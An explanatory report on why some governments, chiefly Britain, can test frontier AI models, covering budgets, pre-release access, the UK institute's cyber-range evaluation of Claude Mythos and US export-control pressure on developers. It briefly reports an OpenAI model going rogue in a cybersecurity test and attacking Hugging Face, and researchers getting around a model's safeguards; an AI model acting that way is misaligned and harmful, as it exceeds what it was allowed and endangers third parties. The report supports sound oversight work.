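# Why some governments can scrutinize frontier AI and others cannot

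## What a government needs to test frontier AI, and which governments have it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company tests a new model before release and usually publishes a summary of the results. For some years governments had little other information about the models. In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a public body to run its own tests, and about a dozen governments have since created bodies with similar names.

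Governments want to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, and whether it might do things its developer never intended. A company about to launch a model has a commercial interest in it being judged safe, so governments want an independent assessment. They usually use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well it is protected by safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

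As of December 2026, these public bodies differ greatly in what they can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, regularly tests American models before their public release, while most governments learn about a new model when the public does.

Scrutiny capacity is a government's ability to examine a frontier model and judge the findings with its own staff, tools and access. Most states lack this capacity because they don't have all of these resources themselves. A ministry can learn about a model from a developer's safety report or an ally's tests, but without these resources it cannot tell whether the tests were any good.

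Regulation is the power to set rules for developers and punish those who break them. A state can have this power without being able to test models, and vice versa. UK AISI tests models before release but has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. Conversely, a parliament could require developers to assess their models' risks without giving the regulator staff who could repeat the assessments. The regulator could then fine a company for failing to submit an assessment, but couldn't tell whether a submitted one was correct.

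An evaluation covers only one version of a model, under the conditions the testers chose. Passing one does not amount to getting a licence. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute's first year, treats the science as too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

### The parts of scrutiny capacity

To test frontier AI, a government needs six things: staff, money and computing power, pre-release access to models, secure facilities, legal power, and a way for findings to inform decisions. A government can be strong in one and lack another entirely.

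The AI Security Institute has set out several methods for testing a model. In automated tests, the model answers long lists of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a job with many steps. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, by rewording prompts, retraining the model on a narrow task, or connecting it to software that lets it use a computer. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the results depend on the staff's skill.

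Time limits what testers can do before a launch. By the institute's early estimate, an automated first pass took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A standard round with manual work took one to two weeks of testing, and a full investigation with expert red teaming took several weeks. A government with three good engineers could manage the automated pass on most models but would struggle to complete a full investigation of any.

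A government needs money to hire technical staff and, increasingly, to buy computing. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full annual cost of one technical employee at the American testing centre at about $350,000, of which salary is a little over half. At that rate, $10 million a year pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. Current models can work on a task for many hours and often do better the longer they run, so a tester who can't afford long runs can record a failure where a patient attacker would have succeeded. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which UK AISI said that the most informative evaluations "may be expensive" and that cheap ones can understate the risk.

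Testers can have different levels of access to a model. An ordinary customer can use it only after release and with its safeguards on. Pre-release access lets an outside body test it before the developer releases it. The developer may also supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. On 5 May 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. The centre was first the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence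 (CAISSI).

A government doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can download its trained parameters and test it. CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, has assessed several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST's website. But testing normally starts after a model is published, when nobody can recall it.

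When one government office gets access to a model, other offices don't automatically get it too. IFP notes that the American agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, even though Anthropic is an American company.

Testing facilities must be secure against intruders and able to contain the models being tested. A developer has little reason to lend an unreleased model to an office that a foreign intelligence service could enter, and tests for biological or cyber misuse draw on sensitive information about how attackers work. The models themselves are now a hazard too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director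 tells lawmakers* covered a hearing where the congressman who sponsors the bill on CAISSI cited the episode. On 1 October the AI Security Institute published a description of recent security changes to its own tests and the work that remained.

If a developer refuses to provide a model for testing, a government needs legal power to compel access. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has that power, so both work by agreement with companies. The European Commission can demand information and access under the EU's AI Act. A regulator with this power still needs people who know which experiments to run.

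Finally, somebody with authority has to receive the results and be able to use them. British testers sit close to the centre of government. Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and, at the same time, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At the end of November, the institute's two directors signed an open letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Testers can also send findings straight to the developer. Transformer reviewed the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to the American centre.

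### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release, calling it too powerful. Outside testers therefore needed Anthropic's consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had that consent and published its results within days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* omits the terms of access, including when testing began and whether Anthropic removed any safeguards. AISI does list pre-deployment access to leading models among its standing resources.

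The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them.

Such puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real break-in combines many, so the institute had also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview network access, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and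 it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving with more tokens at the 100 million limit, so an attacker who could pay for more might have done better.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. For a security official, though, the exact rate matters less than the fact that the model succeeded at all.

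The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the computers that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the testers learned little about its skill with industrial systems. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. But their ranges had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended networks.

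The failure lasted only until May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and beat Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If a government had bought a single test in April, the results would have been out of date within about five weeks.

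Ministers acted on the April result at once. On 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk, obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

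The ministers' letter omits the testers' doubt about well-defended systems. It also states without qualification that frontier AI capabilities double every four months. UK AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months and covered only cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, which covered the May test, reported that it was unclear whether the newest models marked a faster trend or a single jump. The letter's practical advice would have been sound either way.

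Staff, computing, access and a short route to ministers all contributed here within about a week, but legal power played no part. The government could tell British firms to tighten their security, but Anthropic still decided who could use Mythos.

### Eleven governments compared

Comparing governments by budget is difficult, even for the two with the best records. CAISSI, the American centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. IFP counts $15 million because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Published comparisons differ as a result. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost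 six times the American one. Both use the same British figure of £66 million a year, between $80 million and $90 million, but different American figures.

Two further sums have been proposed for the American centre, but it has not received either. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a bill to put the centre into law would provide $20 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promises the British institute an additional £120 million without specifying the years. That would nearly triple the institute's budget if spent in one year, but raise its annual budget by less than half if spread over four.

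The table shows only what is in public records. A dash means there is no firm public figure. "None confirmed" means no arrangement has been publicly confirmed, though there may be some that neither side has announced.

| Government and main body | Staff | Budget | Legal power over frontier developers | Known pre-release access | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: UK AISI | Over 100 technical | £66m a year; a further £120m (announced total, no period given) | None of its own | Leading models, by agreement | 2026 |
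| United States: CAISSI | Official headcount unpublished; less than a third of UK AISI's, by Transformer's comparison | $10m a year, or $15m with a temporary loan | None of its own | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 |
| European Union: EU AI Office | Over 125 in the whole office, most of them not testers | €46.5m (set-up total); annual figure unpublished | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | None confirmed | 2024–26 |
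| China: China AI Safety and Development Association | Unpublished | Unpublished | None of its own; the internet regulator controls the launch of public chatbots | Regulator's checks on domestic services before launch | 2023–25 |
| Japan: Japan AISI | About 30; government plan for about 200 | – | None of its own | None confirmed | 2025 |
| Singapore: Singapore AISI | – | S$50m (multi-year total for the host centre) | None of its own | None confirmed | 2022–24 |
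| South Korea: Korea AISI | About 30 (planned at launch) | – | A ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | None confirmed | 2024–26 |
| Canada: Canadian AISI | – | C$50m over five years (multi-year total) | None of its own | None confirmed | 2024 |
| France: INESIA | Draws on four existing bodies | – | None of its own; the EU enforces the rules on general-purpose models | None confirmed | 2025 |
| Australia: Australian AISI | – | A$29.9m (announced total) | None of its own | None confirmed | 2025 |
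| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Network of universities and other partners | – | None of its own | None confirmed | 2025 |

Most of the staff and budget figures below the American row come from founding announcements, so they are a better guide to what a government planned than to what it has now. Some of these bodies will have grown since. Staff numbers are uncertain even for a well-documented institute like UK AISI, whose website gives over 100 technical staff on one page and still gives over 30 on another.

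An institute's name is a poor guide to whether it can test frontier AI. Canada's institute goes by CAISI, as the American centre did until recently. Singapore's is a research centre at a university. France's is an arrangement among existing public bodies and has no legal existence of its own. China's is an association of research institutions that presents the country's safety work abroad, while a regulator carries out the pre-launch checks on chatbots, which concern political content as much as danger. The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator and a funder of AI projects, and its 125 people are the staff of the whole office, so that figure is not comparable with UK AISI's 100 technical staff.

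Headline budgets can understate or overstate a government's capacity to test frontier AI. UK AISI's £66 million a year doesn't reflect its priority use of national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The American total leaves out testers whose salaries come from other agencies' budgets. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce on national security testing, led by CAISSI, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Canada's C$50 million overstates its capacity because it is spread over five years, at C$10 million a year, and part of it pays for academic research grants, which may produce good science but don't give testers access to unreleased models.

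IFP calculates that CAISI would have about $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. IFP asks for $84 million, about a tenth of that, because the cost of testing a model does not rise with the population of the country that tests it. This puts small states at a disadvantage, since a thorough evaluation of Mythos costs Singapore about as much as it costs the United States.

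## Political leaders who took catastrophic risk seriously

One explanation is that a government gains the capacity to scrutinize frontier AI when its leader wants it, and that leaders want it once they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. The best evidence for this is Britain in 2023. In June, the department in charge of AI policy employed one specialist in frontier AI. By November, it had a research team, promises of access from the leading companies and a permanent institute. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was personally involved at nearly every stage. Cost can't fully explain why few other governments spent anything close to what Britain did. Britain began by spending about £50 million a year on testing frontier AI, which any large economy could have afforded.

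### From growth plan to testing team

In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, well-known people in the field began to warn publicly about AI. In March, Elon Musk and many researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

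Sunak's government had set up its taskforce before most of this happened. It announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March and gave it £100 million on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* gave growth as the main reason. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capabilities in the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The money was for infrastructure and AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers did not mention testing American companies' unreleased models, and they raised safety chiefly because people and businesses would only adopt systems they trusted.

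Matt Clifford, a technology investor who also chaired a government agency for high-risk research, had helped design the taskforce and advised Sunak on it until it had a chair. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies, according to TIME's profile. He said that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but until then had none for communicating with OpenAI or Anthropic.

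On 24 May, Sunak met three of those company heads at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats", and records the companies' agreement to work with the taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his guests by turning from a polite discussion of the economy to the dangers of AI. He asked why they had signed the statement on extinction, invited them to a summit in the autumn, and got each of them to promise his government access to new models before release.

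One detail is doubtful because the statement came out six days after the Downing Street meeting, although Sunak may have heard about it early. The promise of access is better documented. Sunak announced it at a London technology conference in June as a commitment to "early or priority access" for research and safety. He later recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. The article traces the institute to the meeting, but the taskforce and its funding already existed by then.

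The meeting seems to have affected what the money was for. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written a yearly report on AI since 2018, as the taskforce's chair. He sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now put safety research first, with the coming summit as its immediate purpose. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, when Hogarth published its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI, and didn't mention the public-service pilots.

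Hogarth had found one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had over 50 years' experience between them, and by the end of October they had 150 (Hogarth, 2023). The government had acquired a working team over a single summer, although years of experience are a generous measure of it. One professor can add a decade or more while keeping another job, and Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford.

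### The Bletchley summit

A week before the summit, Sunak made his case in a speech at the Royal Society, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He quoted the statement on extinction but called loss of control over AI the most unlikely of the dangers, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even on a small chance. He said that only the companies were testing the models, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI.

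In October 2023, Bloomberg's Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other governments to state that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, which the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair.

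On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a smaller session on testing. Clifford, who had led the negotiations, told MPs a week later that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The agreement wasn't binding, and he said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The governments were those of the G7 rich democracies, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. China attended a parallel meeting of ministers but not this session because, Clifford said, Chinese and Western companies served separate markets and Britain had no broad security cooperation with Beijing.

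The government turned the taskforce into the institute on the same day. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate models, do research and share information with other governments, but would not be a regulator. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the same committee that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain this level of funding to the end of the decade.

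### What a prime minister could supply

A science ministry could have written the same plan but would have struggled to carry it out in six months, because it lacked Sunak's power to move people. He released Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, to direct the taskforce, and Hogarth credited Ilott and his civil servants with much of its early pace. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined the advisory board. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led the work on the summit and on setting up the institute.

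Sunak's ministers said the taskforce would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, attribute that unit's success to clear targets, a protected budget, fast approval by ministers and freedom to make risky bets. They wrote in 2026, when Andy Burnham's government was copying the model again for a new AI taskforce led by Ilott.

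Hogarth wrote in his first report that the 2023 taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", including Treasury controls on spending and the usual policies on conflicts of interest. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes some help the AI Security Institute later got with recruitment, such as quicker approvals for specialist posts. The institute's fourth progress report mentions the "difficulties and bureaucracy" it had overcome but gives no details. So a sponsor may have helped less by waiving the rules than by getting other officials to apply them quickly.

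Sunak could also deal directly with chief executives, and in one meeting he got three companies to promise early access to their models. A junior minister who asked Altman for the same thing would probably have got a meeting with OpenAI's policy staff. But the companies' promise was vague, and Sunak's officials spent months working out what it meant.

According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, or trained parameters. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust the models to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs and that individual testers needn't identify themselves,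 while the testers would keep classified information out of their questions. For example, a tester could ask for help with a harmless virus, since a model that gave expert advice on that could also give it on a dangerous one.

In August, Hogarth declined to tell TIME what access, if any, the government had secured. In November, more than five months after the Downing Street meeting, Clifford told MPs that officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements with the three companies. Sunak's involvement got the talks started, but it didn't give his officials much power in them.

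The summit gave everyone a deadline. GPT-4, which then ran the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Neither the companies nor the government could predict what those models would be able to do, which Clifford said was why Sunak wanted governments to meet before the end of 2023. The taskforce needed something to show them, and its researchers opened each of the summit's discussions on risk with early results. Mian admitted that many of these results hadn't been peer reviewed, but he called the summit an important test for the new team. Without a fixed date to present to foreign ministers and company heads, the researchers could reasonably have spent the autumn designing better experiments.

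### Policy windows, and why Washington spent less

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave a general account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy to learn why an idea that officials had ignored for years could suddenly become law. He described three mostly independent streams of problems, policies and politics. Events and statistics draw attention to problems. Specialists develop policies, often long before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, new personnel and shifts in public mood. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change, and it usually closes soon. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use the opening to connect their favoured solution to the problem and to a politician who wants to act.

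This fits Britain in 2023 well. ChatGPT and the public warnings supplied the problem. In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, compared ChatGPT's release to the launch of Sputnik. The Vaccine Taskforce provided a model for the solution, and the AI version already had £100 million but no chair and little settled work. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was urging that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Clifford, de Zoete and Hogarth were the entrepreneurs.

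The politics were unusually easy. Sunak had a parliamentary majority and an interest in technology, and he was offering to act on the danger without regulating anyone. In his speech, he asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. Without new regulation, the companies had little to object to. When the institute opened, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included endorsements from Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and executives at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

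Kingdon's theory also explains the hurry, since Sunak lost office eight months after the summit. But it can describe almost any reform after the fact, because it is hard to tell that a window was open until someone has used it. A country with the same problem and a different result is therefore a better test.

The United States also had leaders who took catastrophic risk seriously. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House on 4 May 2023, almost three weeks before Sunak's meeting, and President Biden dropped in. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and his administration launched its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. That institute, which became CAISI in 2025, began with about $10 million a year. On Mian's figures,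 Britain was spending about six times as much, at £50 million (roughly $63 million) a year. TIME put the British budget at around ten times the American one, but it compared two years of British money with one year of American money.

American leaders heard the same warnings as British leaders, from many of the same people, but funded far less testing. The main difference was probably control of the budget. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get £100 million for a project he cares about, while a president has to ask Congress. Biden also had an option that Sunak lacked, because the companies were American. His order used a law from the Korean War to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, so he may have felt less need for a large testing team. The British case depended on a leader who was not only worried but also controlled the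 money and chose to spend it on testers.

The nine companies at Bletchley made their pledge to about ten governments at once, so Canada, Japan and Australia could in principle ask for the same early tests as Britain. Britain already had people who could run them, and its institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, at least three of them before launch. Three years after the pledge, the other three countries still have no publicly confirmed pre-release access. The companies may have preferred a few partners, and the pledge gave no government a right to anything. But most of these governments had no team in 2023 that could have taken up the offer, which supports the view that Sunak's early decision to hire mattered.

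Britain had other advantages that year, including a respected intelligence agency and a large group of AI researchers in London. With only one successful country, we can't tell which of these was essential. A leader as keen as Sunak in a country with neither might well have produced only a summit and a small policy unit.

### "Apocalyptic concerns"

Many people at the time thought Sunak was worrying about the wrong things. After his speech, experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* complained that speculative catastrophes were taking attention from harms AI was already causing. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of engineering, argued that forecasting by extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random.

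The best-known criticism came in February 2024 from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the committee thought the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" were exaggerated. It wanted more focus on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual abuse images. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, feared that caution about "far-off and improbable risks" would make Britain miss an AI goldrush. She also warned that established companies might use predictions of disaster to obtain rules that shut out open-source developers and smaller rivals.

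Clifford and Mian had answered much of this three months earlier, at the Commons hearing. Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks, because twelve months was a long time in AI and the next generation of models was less than a year away. Mian thought press reports had "massively oversold" the split between people concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential ones. They said the summit had covered both. In one demonstration, the taskforce's researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when a user seemed to be working class.

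Tarassenko's objection is a good argument against prediction, but it is also a reason to test. If nobody can predict what the next model will do, a government that wants to know has to examine it. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung defended the institute this way, arguing that people who feared AI might help with cyberattacks or resist human control should measure whether it could.

The peers' criticism was stronger against regulation than against testing. Rules based on a mistaken fear could have shut small companies out of the market. A testing team set up because of the same fear would have cost about £50 million a year and would still have learned about cyberattacks, which were on the peers' own list. The institute's 2026 finding that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network would have been useful even to a government that thought the risk of extinction absurd.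 But the institute's founding paper did not list images of child abuse among its priorities, so on that point the committee had identified a real choice.

Baroness Stowell's worry about closeness to the companies has lasted longer. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the fee to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets former ministers' jobs, found in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that, apart from large events, he had met the company only once as prime minister, at the Downing Street meeting. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions he had made in office. Clifford has also since joined Anthropic. A writer for openDemocracy attacked the move, saying it made a joke of Britain's hopes for sovereign AI. Neither appointment shows that the institute's tests were lenient. But its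 founders needed the companies' goodwill from the first day, and a sceptic could fairly ask for more than their assurances.

### A role for Britain after Brexit

Sunak may instead have taken up catastrophic risk to gain a diplomatic role for Britain. Britain had left the European Union and had no vote on the AI Act, which the EU was negotiating in 2023. A summit on a new subject, attended by both the United States and China, would show that Britain still mattered.

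His own words give this some support. In the October speech he called sharing the institute's work "in keeping with the UK's historic role on the international stage", and promised that leadership in safety would bring jobs and investment. The founding paper set out the goal of making Britain a "global hub" for safety research. Britain's ambition to lead on AI internationally also predated the alarm about catastrophic risk. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, recounts that Britain was a founding member of an international partnership on AI in 2020, and that its national AI centre, the Alan Turing Institute, had worked with the Council of Europe on AI and human rights since that year. She connects the summit with a technology strategy the government published in 2023.

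Diplomacy doesn't explain everything Sunak did, however. He could have hosted a summit and secured a declaration without hiring machine-learning researchers or promising to fund them until 2030. He also didn't need other governments to endorse the word "catastrophic", which can only have made agreement harder. A diplomat might answer that the testing team made the summit credible. On the day the institute opened, Singapore and the United States agreed to work with it, and Britain could hardly have offered them that partnership without technical staff.

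The order of events is better evidence of the government's motives than the speeches are. In April, the government cited growth and national standing as its reasons and planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and public services. By September, after the warnings and the Downing Street meeting, it was spending the money on people who could test models for dangerous capabilities. The government probably funded the taskforce out of ambition for Britain and turned it into a testing team out of concern about catastrophe. If Sunak had cared only about growth and prestige, the money might well have gone to infrastructure and public services as first planned.

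## Leverage over developers from hosting them or from market size

The nine companies that promised at Bletchley in 2023 to let governments test their models early could still choose which governments got to do so. Testing takes up a developer's time, exposes trade secrets and may reveal a problem that delays a launch. Someone who doubts that Sunak mattered much could therefore argue that companies give access to governments that can help or hurt them, and only promise it to the rest. Governments that can help or hurt a developer have leverage, meaning they can get it to grant access or information it would rather withhold.

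A government can get leverage over AI developers by hosting them or by controlling access to many of their customers. A host state is one where a frontier developer has its headquarters and is subject to its law. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China hosts the main Chinese developers. The European Union hosts only smaller developers, such as France's Mistral, but American companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Britain is a partial host because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is owned by an American company.

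### What a host state can do

A host state can sue a developer, subpoena its documents and stop its products from leaving the country. Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so an export order can bar some of a company's own staff from its model.

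Governments are also large customers. A defence ministry can write testing rights into a contract, or stop buying from a company that refuses them. If the tests are secret, a developer needs staff with security clearances to learn exactly what the testers found. A host government can also do a company favours, such as warning it about foreign spies or vouching for a product that other officials distrust.

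A host state may not have to use these powers, because having them can be enough. A commerce secretary who could restrict a company's exports can often get what he wants by phoning its chief executive.

### The United States in June and July 2026

The Trump administration used several of these methods within six weeks, although it started with a voluntary scheme. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models counted. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials and developers would choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory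 licensing of model releases.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on 9 June: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either version to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

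The ban could also have shut out other governments' testers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on access by "any foreign national" and says UK AISI was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Read literally, the order barred the institute's British staff from testing the model further.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find several software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Four members of Congress, two from each party,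 wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the evidence. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard and why it had apparently skipped the public process for controlling a new technology.

Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, whatever the merits of the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" in daily talks. He lifted the remaining controls four days later. In return, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future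 models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company broke these commitments.

The agreement should help American testers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised them expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also offered its own technical staff and a "significant compute allocation". Free computing is worth a lot to a testing centre with a budget of about $10 million a year, but it also makes the testers more dependent on a company they are supposed to judge.

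But the export order did not cause all of this. Anthropic had worked for nearly two years with American testers, who had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The order probably got the US government more resources and earlier access from a developer that was already cooperating.

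OpenAI's case is better evidence for informal pressure, because the government issued no order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. This was the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman the day before because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

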